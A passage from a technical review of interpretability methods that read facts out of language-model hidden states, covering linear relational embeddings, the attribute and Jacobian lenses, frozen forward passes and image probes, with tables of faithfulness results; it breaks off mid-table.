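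Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer ℓ separately for each relation, using the layer where edits based on the map most often changed the model's answer as intended. They set the slope factor β once per model, at the value where the success of these edits correlated best with faithfulness across relations. Since neither choice maximises faithfulness for a given relation, the published scores may be somewhat below the best the method can achieve.

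### What the averaging assumes

Hernandez and colleagues justify the average by splitting the model's computation into an affine part and a deviation:

F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), with E[ε(s)] = 0 and E[ε′(s)] = 0,

where E is the average over subjects and ε′ is the Jacobian of ε. In words, both the deviations and their slopes cancel out on average. Differentiating gives F′(s) = W + ε′(s), so the mean of F′ is W, and the mean Jacobian of eight randomly chosen subjects is an unbiased estimate of W.

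Any differentiable F, however curved, satisfies both conditions if we define W as the mean Jacobian over all subjects and b as the mean of F(s) − Ws. So the conditions don't imply that F is linear. The substantive assumption is that ε is small, which averaging can't guarantee.

The constant b needs one more condition. The derivation defines it as the mean of F(s) − Ws, using the averaged W, but the algorithm averages F(s_i) − J_i s_i, using each subject's own Jacobian. Substituting the formula for F gives

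F(s) − F′(s)s = b + ε(s) − ε′(s)s,

so the algorithm's constant is unbiased only if E[ε′(s)s] is zero too. That fails if the slope changes systematically with s.

The earlier two-coordinate example, F(s₁, s₂) = (s₁s₂, s₁ + s₂²), illustrates both points. The outputs are the scores for "trumpet" and "guitar". Take one guitarist at (1, 2) and one trumpeter at (6, 3):

| | Jacobian rows | Output | Constant |
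|---|---|---|---|
| Guitarist (1, 2) | (2, 1), (1, 4) | (2, 5) | (−2, −4) |
| Trumpeter (6, 3) | (3, 6), (1, 6) | (18, 15) | (−18, −9) |
| Average | (2.5, 3.5), (1, 5) | (10, 10) | (−10, −6.5) |

For a new subject at (8, 4), the true scores are (32, 24), so the answer is "trumpet". The map from the guitarist alone gives (18, 20), so its top answer is wrong. The averaged map gives (24, 21.5), so its top answer is right, although both scores are too low. The constant in the derivation would be (10, 10) − W(3.5, 2.5) = (−7.5, −6) instead of (−10, −6.5), and would make the map exact at both of the subjects used to build it. The two constants give the same top answers here, but they may not in other cases.

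### The slope factor

In GPT-J, the slope factor made a large difference to mean faithfulness across relations:

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

At β = 0, the map returns the same vector for every subject, so a constant answer scores 0.17. At β = 1, the map is the average of the first-order approximations. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes between subjects.

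Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rewrite the map in a form that makes the role of β clearer:

LRE(s) = mean of F(s_i) + β × mean of J_i(s − s_i).

The first term is the average output for the example subjects and is the same for everyone. Only the second term depends on the new musician. If β is too small, the shared term dominates and the map gives nearly everyone the same instrument. (This version also multiplies the J_i s_i part of the constant by β, which the original formula does not. The two differ by a fixed vector and coincide at β = 1.)

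The best value of β varies more than the "one per model" rule suggests. Merullo and colleagues fitted a separate β for each relation to avoid disadvantaging any of them. In a study of word forms described below, the best value for GPT-J was 7, three times the value Hernandez and colleagues found for the same model.

### Scoring the map

Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how often the map and the model give the same top token. They tested subjects outside the eight examples, excluding any for which the model's answer was wrong, and averaged the results over 24 random sets of eight examples.

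The filter on correct answers matters when comparing studies. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) reports a mean faithfulness of only 0.41 for LREs built from eight examples on the same relations. But the paper compares the LRE's output with the true object instead of the model's answer. GPT-J gives the correct object for only about half of the facts in the dataset, so a perfect copy of the model would also score badly on that measure.

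Only the first token of the object counts, which can produce false matches. Many universities start with "University of", so a map that always returned "University" would score well on them. With GPT-J's tokenizer, the first token uniquely identifies 93% of objects on average across relations, and every object in 33 of the 47 relations. The exceptions are mostly names. The 69 universities share 37 distinct first tokens, and the 968 fathers share 400. LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into digits, so the first token of every president's birth year is "1". Hernandez and colleagues therefore left the two relations about years out of their LLaMA results.

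These collisions can only raise the map's scores, so they are a good reason to distrust the 0.64 for universities, but they can't explain the very low scores for parents' names.

### Results on 47 relations

The dataset has about 11,000 subject–object pairs across 47 relations. Of the 26 factual relations, six come from the database Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, a collection of facts for research on model editing. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the other 21: eight commonsense relations, six linguistic ones, and seven that capture biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. They tested GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, released between 2019 and 2023.

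In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. But the range was enormous:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Layer (of 28) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 3 | 0.88 |
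| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 6 | 0.76 |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 8 | 0.41 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 8 | 0.07 |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6 | 0.06 |

Hernandez and colleagues introduce the method with the instrument relation, which scores 0.59, the average over all relations.

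Linear methods fail most clearly on the CEO relation. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies (a table in the paper's appendix puts the number nearer 90), so the information is in the model. But no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6%, at any layer or with any choice of examples. They conclude that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure for these facts.

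On their project page, the researchers suggest that when the objects are people or companies, there are too many for the model to encode in a single state. The results in the table only partly support this. The method works almost perfectly for past tenses, which have 76 different objects for 76 verbs, but does badly for the 44 Pokémon. However, a verb's past tense usually resembles the verb, while a company's name doesn't indicate who runs it.

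Some of the high scores come from very few subjects. The dataset has 24 countries with their capitals. Eight serve as examples, which leaves 16 for testing, so each country changes the score by about six points. The 24 repetitions reduce the noise from the choice of examples but add no new countries. A high score is also less impressive when there are few possible answers. Merullo and colleagues warn that faithfulness can be high because a model often predicts the same token, as models do early in training. The age group associated with an occupation has only two possible answers, so a faithfulness of 0.68 is unimpressive.

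The same relations tended to be linear in all three models. The rank correlation of faithfulness across relations was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Faithfulness still varies widely across relations in newer models. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found it was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

### Simpler maps and other prompts

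Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE, which has millions of entries, with several simpler maps. The logit lens amounts to setting W to the identity and b to zero. A translation, s + b, keeps the identity but adds the average difference between o and s. Classic word-vector arithmetic uses this method: the vector from France to Paris should also lead from Spain to Madrid. Both maps were much less faithful than the LRE in GPT-J, so the model does more than shift the subject's vector by a fixed amount. A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples was also less faithful.

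LREs built from the input embedding of the subject's last token, before any layer had processed it, performed much worse. This is what one would expect if the early layers have to add facts to the subject's hidden state before a linear map can retrieve them. The two exceptions were the gender associated with a first name and the year of a president's election, for which the search over layers selected the input embedding as the best starting point.

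Hernandez and colleagues also tested a more worrying possibility, that the solved examples in the prompt reveal the relation before the model reaches the test subject. Attention can carry information from these examples into the subject's hidden state. After seven guitarists and trumpeters, the model might already have begun computing an instrument by the time it reaches "Davis", and the LRE would only complete the computation. They applied the same maps to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The maps achieved similar faithfulness, so the information was available without the examples.

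The wording of the relation hardly affected faithfulness. Four ways of asking for a country's capital scored between 0.84 and 0.87, and three ways of asking about an athlete's sport scored between 0.78 and 0.81. For occupations the range was 0.41 to 0.46, well within the variation between random sets of examples. These similar scores show that linearity does not depend on a particular wording. But Hernandez and colleagues built a new LRE for each wording, so the scores do not show that one matrix works for all of them.

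### Why faithfulness drops in late layers

The quality of an LRE depends on the layer from which it takes s. For the relation between athletes and their sports in GPT-J, faithfulness was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fell sharply. For other relations, faithfulness also rose up to some layer and then fell.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state holds information about the athlete in the middle layers, but that in the late layers the model replaces it with information for predicting the next token, which after "LeBron James" is "plays". To support this, they removed the relation's wording from the prompt, leaving lines such as "Roger Federer tennis", so that the sport was the next token after the name. Faithfulness then kept rising through the late layers.

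This experiment can't really show whether the model erases anything in ordinary prompts. If the sport comes directly after the name, the model predicts it from the hidden state at the last token of the name. The subject representation and the object state are then at the same position, and as ℓ approaches the last layer they become the same vector. The map between them approaches the identity, so faithfulness has to rise towards 100% either way.

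Another, simpler explanation for the drop is that later layers no longer use s. In an ordinary prompt, s can affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers that copy information from the subject to the final position. Geva and colleagues found that this copying happens mostly in the middle-to-upper layers. Once it is over, changing s no longer changes o, so the Jacobian is close to zero and the LRE returns roughly the same answer for every subject, even though the sport could still be perfectly readable from the hidden state. A trained probe could distinguish the two explanations, since it doesn't depend on whether later layers use the state. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes worked best 50–80% of the way through the network, later than any layer in the table above, though they studied other models and other facts.

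### Faithfulness and claim (b)

A faithful LRE is better evidence for claim (b) than a probe with the same score because, apart from the choice of ℓ and β, it comes entirely from the model's outputs and derivatives at eight subjects. If the computation were strongly nonlinear between subjects, these derivatives would poorly predict the model's outputs for other subjects. For comparatives, the map agrees with GPT-J 98% of the time from layer 10 onwards, so the attention heads and MLPs of the remaining 18 layers have almost the same effect on the top answer as one matrix and one vector.

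But the need for a slope factor shows that the computation is not literally affine. An affine function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its first-order approximation is exact and the best β is 1. In GPT-J, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased mean faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59, so the output changes by more than the derivatives imply. This suggests that, for the relations with high scores, the output changes in roughly the same direction for every subject, but the predicted size of the change needs correcting. Faithfulness checks only the top token, so a more direct test would be to compare the Jacobians at different subjects or measure the distance between LRE(s) and o.

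The result also covers only the computation from layer ℓ onward, and only facts that the model retrieves correctly. The LRE takes s as its input, so the earlier layers could turn "Miles" and "Davis" into a state that encodes many facts in an arbitrarily non-linear way.

A low score is harder to interpret. The computation may be nonlinear, as Hernandez and colleagues conclude for CEOs, or eight local derivatives may be a poor estimate of a linear map that exists. A probe fitted to many more companies could in principle recover their CEOs linearly, and claim (a) would then hold even though the LRE had failed.

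Christ and colleagues tested whether these maps are specific to their relations by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, a university degree and an occupation were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 in any combination. Maps for a landmark's country and a country's main language also worked on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country that goes with this", and not particular relations. Some of the overlap is more superficial. The map for the first letter of a word works on superlatives, probably because "biggest" starts with the same letters as "big".

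They trained their maps on the true objects instead of differentiating the model, so the finding may not carry over fully to LREs. If it does, a faithful map for "is the capital of" does not necessarily represent that relation as distinct from neighbouring ones. This would not count against claim (b), because the model itself may retrieve "country" in the same way for cities and for landmarks. Hernandez and colleagues also found that edits computed from the maps usually change the model's answers, but that is evidence for claim (c).

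### The attribute lens

An LRE can be applied to any hidden state of the right size, so it can also serve as a readout, which Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. The attribute lens applies the LRE for a chosen relation to a hidden state h, then applies the unembedding to the result to list the most likely objects for that relation. The logit lens instead lists likely next tokens.

Their example is the phrase "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a US senator who had played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. The LRE for sports decodes "basketball" from the phrase's hidden states, and the LRE for universities decodes "Princeton" from the same states. Neither word appears in the phrase, and neither has to be the next word.

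They then used the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. One kind of prompt states the falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begins the sentence a third time. The other kind states it once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. Without the distraction, GPT-J answers correctly for all 11,891 facts. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top tokens in the model's own output and in the attribute lens applied to the last mention of the subject.

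| Prompt | Readout | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | Model's output | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column exaggerates the contrast, because Hernandez and colleagues chose prompts on which the model almost never gives the true answer. The lens's scores are more informative. By the time the model reaches the last "England", it has already processed the claim about Oslo, so attention could have written "Oslo" into that word's hidden state. The lens still ranked the true answer first in most cases. Its scores of 0.54 and 0.63 are close to the LRE's average faithfulness of 0.59 on honest prompts, so the false claim seems to have little effect on the subject's hidden state,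 though the mix of relations may differ. The model apparently retrieves London-related information about England as usual and then, at the end of the prompt, copies "Oslo" from the earlier text.

Using the lens as a lie detector would require knowing which relation to look for and having a good LRE for it, so it would not work for the relation between a company and its CEO. If the model has learned a falsehood, the lens will return that falsehood.

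### Word forms without a constant

Paccanaro and Hinton's original linear relational embedding had no constant term. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) examined which relations the averaged Jacobian works for in this stricter form, with Ws instead of βWs + b.

They tested 38 of the 40 relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs per relation. These cover inflection (child, children), derivation (fulfill, fulfillment), encyclopedic facts and word meaning. For each relation they wrote a prompt that fits all 50 pairs. A shorter paper by Xia and Kalita (2025), *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, gives the prompt for nouns ending in "-ment" as "To fulfill results in a". As in the original method, they built each map from eight examples and tested it on the remaining pairs. They took s from layers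 3 to 9 of GPT-J and averaged the score at the best layer over four runs.

| Relations | Ws | βWs + b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| All other relations | 40% | 61% |

The constant is almost unnecessary for morphology, but it accounts for about a third of the score on the other relations. Maps that only add a vector to s, with no matrix, could not reproduce morphology but did fairly well on relations of meaning and fact. Xia and Kalita conclude that the matrix produces alternate forms of a word, while the constant moves from one kind of concept to another.

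The test words are new, so this is better evidence about morphology than the study by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues, which used a definition that random vectors could satisfy.

However, the 90% and 95% scores are close partly because of the slope factor. The model normalises the final vector before computing token scores, so multiplying Ws by a positive number can't change the top token. As β grows, the constant matters less, and the full LRE behaves more like Ws alone. Xia and Kalita used β = 7 for the full LRE, so their morphology comparison was between a map that gives the constant little weight and one that omits it. At β = 2.25 the two maps might have differed more.

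There is also the question of whether the map just copies the word. "Righteousness" may begin with the token "righteous", and then a map that returned its input unchanged would count as faithful. Xia and Kalita checked the top predictions for three relations at a fixed layer:

| Relation | Correct form | Stem only | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
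| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plural results are convincing, especially because they include irregular forms such as "children" and "women". For "-ness" nouns, the map mostly returned the stem, so a high faithfulness score would mean little. The map also did worse on prefixes. Objects in the "un-" relation have only 7 distinct first tokens, compared with 47 for plurals, because most start with "un". Ws cannot supply this shared first token without an added constant.

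Llama-7b gave similar results in English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Ws scored 56% and the full LRE 68%. For the typical colours of things, Ws scored 19%, the full LRE 70%, and a map that only added a constant 45%. So the contrast between word forms and facts holds in other languages, but the 12-point gap for plurals is hard to call near-equivalence. Xia and Kalita did not test whether edits based on Ws change the model's answers.

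### Freezing the forward pass

Besides taking a derivative, one can get a linear map out of a model by freezing the quantities that make it non-linear. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on an input and fixes these quantities at their values from that run. An attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors, which would be linear if the weights didn't depend on the input, so *TensorLens* fixes the weights. It also fixes the scaling factor in each normalisation step. In the MLPs, it writes each activation φ(z) as (φ(z)/z) × z and fixes the ratio φ(z)/z. The result is an affine function of the input embeddings that gives exactly the model's output at the original input.

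Freezing part of a function differs from taking its first-order approximation. For example, if f(z) = z² is written as z × z and the first factor is frozen at z = 3, the resulting map is 3z, whereas the tangent at 3 is 6z − 9.

| z | True value | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The tangent is much better close to 3, because it accounts for the change that freezing the factor ignores. Further away it can be worse, and different subjects are not close together.

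Atad and colleagues prove that when the input changes from X to X + e, the frozen map's error is at most ‖T‖‖e‖ + ‖F(X + e) − F(X)‖, where T is the map's matrix. The second term alone is the error of a constant map that always returns F(X). The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer the frozen map to a constant, so evidence for the frozen map has to come from experiments.

For relations, they averaged the frozen maps of three examples and compared the result with an LRE built from the same examples. They tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the factual, commonsense and bias relations of Hernandez and colleagues, and averaged the scores over six random splits. The frozen map matched the model's top answer more often than the LRE did on most relations. On some, such as the age group associated with an occupation, both were close to random guessing.

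The comparison puts the LRE at a disadvantage. Both maps start from the input embeddings, where LREs work badly because the early layers have not yet added any facts. The frozen map also has a matrix for every position in the prompt, while the LRE uses only the subject's last token. For "Miles Davis" at the input, the frozen map can use both names and the LRE only "Davis". Atad and colleagues also had to keep only prompts of the most common length for each relation, because the frozen map needs a matrix per position. The method can freeze any subset of layers, so a fairer test would freeze the layers after ℓ and build both maps from the same subject representation. Without that test, the result shows that freezing is a workable alternative to differentiation when starting from the input, but not that it describes the retrieval of facts from the middle layers any better.

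## Evidence from derivatives averaged over many contexts

To build an LRE, a researcher has to choose a relation and write prompts for it, and the resulting map works only for that relation. The Jacobian lens removes this requirement by averaging the model's derivatives over ordinary text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed one such average per layer for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used these averages to turn hidden states into ranked lists of words. They argue from these lists that language models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access, but the lens can be useful as a linear readout even if that is wrong.

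### One matrix per layer

Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each from text similar to the model's pretraining data. For each position t in a passage and each position t′ at or after it, they differentiated the late-layer hidden state at t′ with respect to the hidden state at t after layer ℓ. The lens matrix is the average of all these derivatives:

J_ℓ = mean over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

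where L is the late layer. To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding U:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ were the identity, this would be the logit lens.

The matrix also assigns each token y a vector v_y = J_ℓᵀg_y, where g_y is the token's unembedding vector. By the same algebra as for relational probes, the token's score before normalisation is v_y·h, which is high when the hidden state h points along v_y.

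A derivative computed on one passage reflects both a concept's general effect on the model's words and how the model uses the concept in that passage. Gurnee and colleagues average derivatives over unrelated passages to keep the general effect and cancel the passage-specific part.

By default, they set L to the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Their pseudocode also sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions has equal weight and all passages are equally long, summing only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalisation removes.

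### The lens beside the LRE

Both methods average Jacobians, but they average over very different things:

| | LRE | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About eight, all on one relation | 1,000 unrelated passages |
| Position of the input state | Last token of the subject | Every position |
| Position of the output state | End of the prompt, where the object comes next | The same position and all later ones |
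| Constant term | Yes | No |
| Slope factor | Yes | No, since the normalisation removes any scaling |
| Same in every prompt | The relation | Nothing |
| Number of maps | One per relation | One per layer |
| Question it suits | Which object does this relation give for this subject? | Which words does this state generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later? |

The LRE prompts for "plays the instrument" all end by calling for an instrument, so they all activate the attention heads that retrieve instruments. Few of the thousand passages call for an instrument. The lens can therefore show "trumpet" at "Davis" only if the model represents trumpets there in a way that makes the word more likely in many contexts.

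This makes the lens a poor test of claim (b), that the computation for a given relation is close to linear. The lens can support claim (a), because it is a linear map and may recover the object. But its readout doesn't show which relation the object belongs to. An LRE's constant term shifts the output towards instruments for any subject, while nothing in the lens restricts its output to instruments.

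### An object that never appears in the text

The lens is most useful when the model has to find an object that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get from web-spinning to "spider" and then from "spider" to 8, so "spider" is the object of one relation and the subject of the next. The lens lists "spider" at the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

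*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the readout on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" enters the list at layer 21 and comes first at layers 22–24. At layer 25, the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not" at the lower layers, and "spider" doesn't appear until after layer 26. This is only one prompt, and someone who knows the answer will spot "spiders" in a list more easily than someone who doesn't.

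Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which fits an affine map at each layer to predict the model's final output. They compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". With increasing depth, the top word under the Jacobian lens changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and then "red", but it gives fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, without first showing "Mars".

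A researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper suggested why training has this effect. A regression uses anything that correlates with the output, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change in the state, so it is more likely to reflect what the state already contains. Averaging over contexts probably also matters. Strengthening "Mars" should also make "red" more likely on this prompt, but not in most passages that mention Mars.

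### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates: two-step factual questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. They counted an intermediate as recovered if it was among the top k words at any layer, and combined the results over a range of k. The Jacobian lens outperformed the other two lenses on all six sets, but its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations. The two-step questions are the most relevant here because they are the closest of the six to subject–object relations.

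The results don't depend much on how the average is taken. Gurnee and colleagues varied several parts of the recipe:

- Taking medians instead of means made little difference.
- Holding the attention patterns fixed during differentiation somewhat increased the effect of removing a token's vector from the hidden state.
- Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage brought no meaningful improvement.
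- With only 10 passages, the lens already beat the other two, and further passages added modest gains.

The invited reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 passages.

The lens predicts the next token poorly. On Sonnet 4.5, its predictions matched the model's less closely than those of either other lens, and through most of the network they were worse than the plain logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to find intermediate steps rather than predict the output. That is reasonable, but it means the quality of a readout has to be judged on prompts whose intermediate steps are known in advance.

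### Long names, missing links and early layers

The lens has one vector per token, so it works poorly for words and names that span several tokens. For "photosynthesis", it shows "phot". On 126 two-step questions whose intermediate answers were one to four tokens long, it succeeded much less often when the intermediate answer was longer. This is a serious limitation for relations whose objects are people or companies.

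Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for longer words. For each word, they average the hidden states at the end of passages that stop just before it, subtract the average for other words, and correct for how the states vary in general. This amounts to training a classifier to detect when the model is about to produce the word. The lens worked about equally well for words of every length, but it sometimes skipped intermediate steps and gave the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

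The readout is also an unstructured list. If "trumpet" and "piano" both appear in it after a sentence about Miles Davis and Bill Evans, the lens doesn't show who plays which. An LRE does connect an object to a subject, because the researcher specifies the subject and the relation.

The third limitation is that readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. LREs give some reason to think the lens misses content. Of the 13 relations in GPT-J tabulated in the previous section, ten had their best layer for edits in the first third of the network, and several of these had high faithfulness. So at least in GPT-J, a relation-specific derivative can recover facts from early hidden states. But GPT-J is much older than Sonnet 4.5, and the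 facts may only become general-purpose "trumpet" or "Paris" directions in later layers.

### What the average approximates

Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the early noise. They compare the lens with the linear map that best predicts the average of the current and later output states, and identify two sources of error. First, no linear map can reproduce a curved function exactly. Second, the average slope of a curved function generally differs from the slope of the best-fitting line, although the two are equal when the inputs follow a normal distribution. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

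This fits the noisy readouts, but the argument has weak points. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that hidden states are far from normally distributed, since a few activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues also add the squared prediction error of the best map to the squared difference between the two matrices without weighting the second term by how much the hidden state varies in each direction. Their sum is correct only if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

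They also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to its near neighbours. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. In a 128-token passage, only 1.6% of the pairs link a position to itself, but these can have a large effect on the average.

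Yan and colleagues built lenses from subsets of the pairs to see which pairs matter, and tested each lens on the same six kinds of task. The table gives the average number of consecutive final layers where the top word is the actual next token, and the number of layer-and-position combinations where an intermediate is among the top 10 words.

| Pairs in the average | Next-token layers | Intermediates, all tasks | Intermediates, two-step questions |
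|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the largest 20% helps on average, and Yan and colleagues recommend this kind of filter, but it does not help with two-step questions. On those questions, leaving out all same-position pairs did not lower the score, while using only those pairs lowered it by a fifth. The part of the lens that recovers intermediate objects therefore seems to come from effects on later positions, even though the lens as a whole favours the next token. This fits the extraction step that Geva and colleagues traced, which relies on attention to the subject.

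### Which directions survive averaging

An average of many matrices may not resemble any of them. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. Their theory explains which directions remain after averaging.

Suppose we nudge a hidden state along a direction v and record the change in the output state at several later positions, in several contexts. The length of J_ℓ v, which is the weight the lens gives to v, is the product of three factors:

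- Magnitude: the average length of the change.
- Lag coherence: how well the changes at different later positions agree, from 0 to 1.
- Context coherence: how well the changes in different contexts agree, from 0 to 1.

Here is an example with two contexts and two later positions, in which every change lies along one output axis:

| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Weight |
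|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Varies by position | 6, −4 | 6, −4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Varies by context | 6, 6 | −4, −4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The steady direction has the smallest effects but the largest weight, because the effects of the other two mostly cancel. Averaging over many contexts therefore suits concepts such as the topic of a document, which affect many later words in a similar way, but not the information that retrieves one particular fact. The fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet matters a great deal after "plays the" but very little in most other sentences. The lens will tend to give the direction for such a fact a low weight, while an LRE preserves it because every prompt in its average contains the relation. An object's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence against a linear encoding.

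Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors on held-out text in the four models. In every model, the lens's leading directions had more coherent effects than random directions. This is partly true by construction, since the leading directions are those with the largest product of the three factors, but the pattern also holds on new text.

In a stronger test, Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. They controlled how long each variable persisted, how quickly it cycled and how much its meaning depended on context. The theory predicted the order in which the lens would pick out the variables, and the results matched it with few exceptions.

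The theory differs from the lens that Gurnee and colleagues use in two ways. Its average starts one position ahead, so it leaves out the same-position effects that Yan and colleagues found to be large. It also describes the main directions of the matrix, whereas each token vector v_y is a mixture of those directions. On the open models, Ostrow and colleagues tested only one layer and one dataset.

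### The failure on GPT-2

In an independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium (124 million and 355 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The main test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, its median rank was 220, against 221 for the logit lens. Using 150 passages instead of 30 didn't help. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in early layers about twentyfold, a much bigger effect than Gurnee and colleagues saw from a similar change, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested.

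The next-token result is unsurprising because the Jacobian lens also comes last on this measure in Sonnet 4.5. A readout can also score better on ranking by favouring common tokens such as commas, whatever the hidden state contains.

A second test is harder to dismiss because it is closer to what the Jacobian lens is meant to capture. It measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse again, at every distance, and in the medium model the gap was wider at longer distances. This test is still an incomplete measure, because the lens estimates what a state makes more likely on average across contexts, and a concept can influence later text without being one of the next five tokens.

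Neither test checks whether the lens can find "spider" in the web question, so it is still unknown whether the lens finds intermediate objects in models of this size. GPT-2 small may not be able to answer such questions, and the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family. The replication shows that the Jacobian lens is not a better predictor for small models, and that its advantage shouldn't be taken for granted in a new model.

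### Asking a fixed question about an image

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, bring the averaged derivative back to one relation at a time, but for images. In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model answers questions about them. Decoder-as-a-Probe (DaP) fixes a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", and differentiates the language model's late-layer state with respect to the vectors that cover the object. Averaging over a few images gives a matrix J, and the score of answer y is

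z_y = g_y·J(v − v₀),

where v is the average of the object's vectors and v₀ is the mean of v over the images used to build J. The question plays the part of the relation, as in an LRE. As in the Jacobian lens, the unembedding vectors supply a direction for every possible answer, including answers absent from the images used to build the map.

A third construction, the linear relational concept (LRC), takes the average output state for one object, such as "France", and uses an approximate inverse of the LRE's matrix to find the matching direction in the subject representation. It needs labelled examples of every object. de Senneville and colleagues compare all three constructions with DaP conceptually, but they only ran an LRC-style variant, which uses DaP's own Jacobian. The table shows accuracy in percent on Qwen3-VL-4B when choosing among four concepts, with 16 images per concept.

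| | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 55.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
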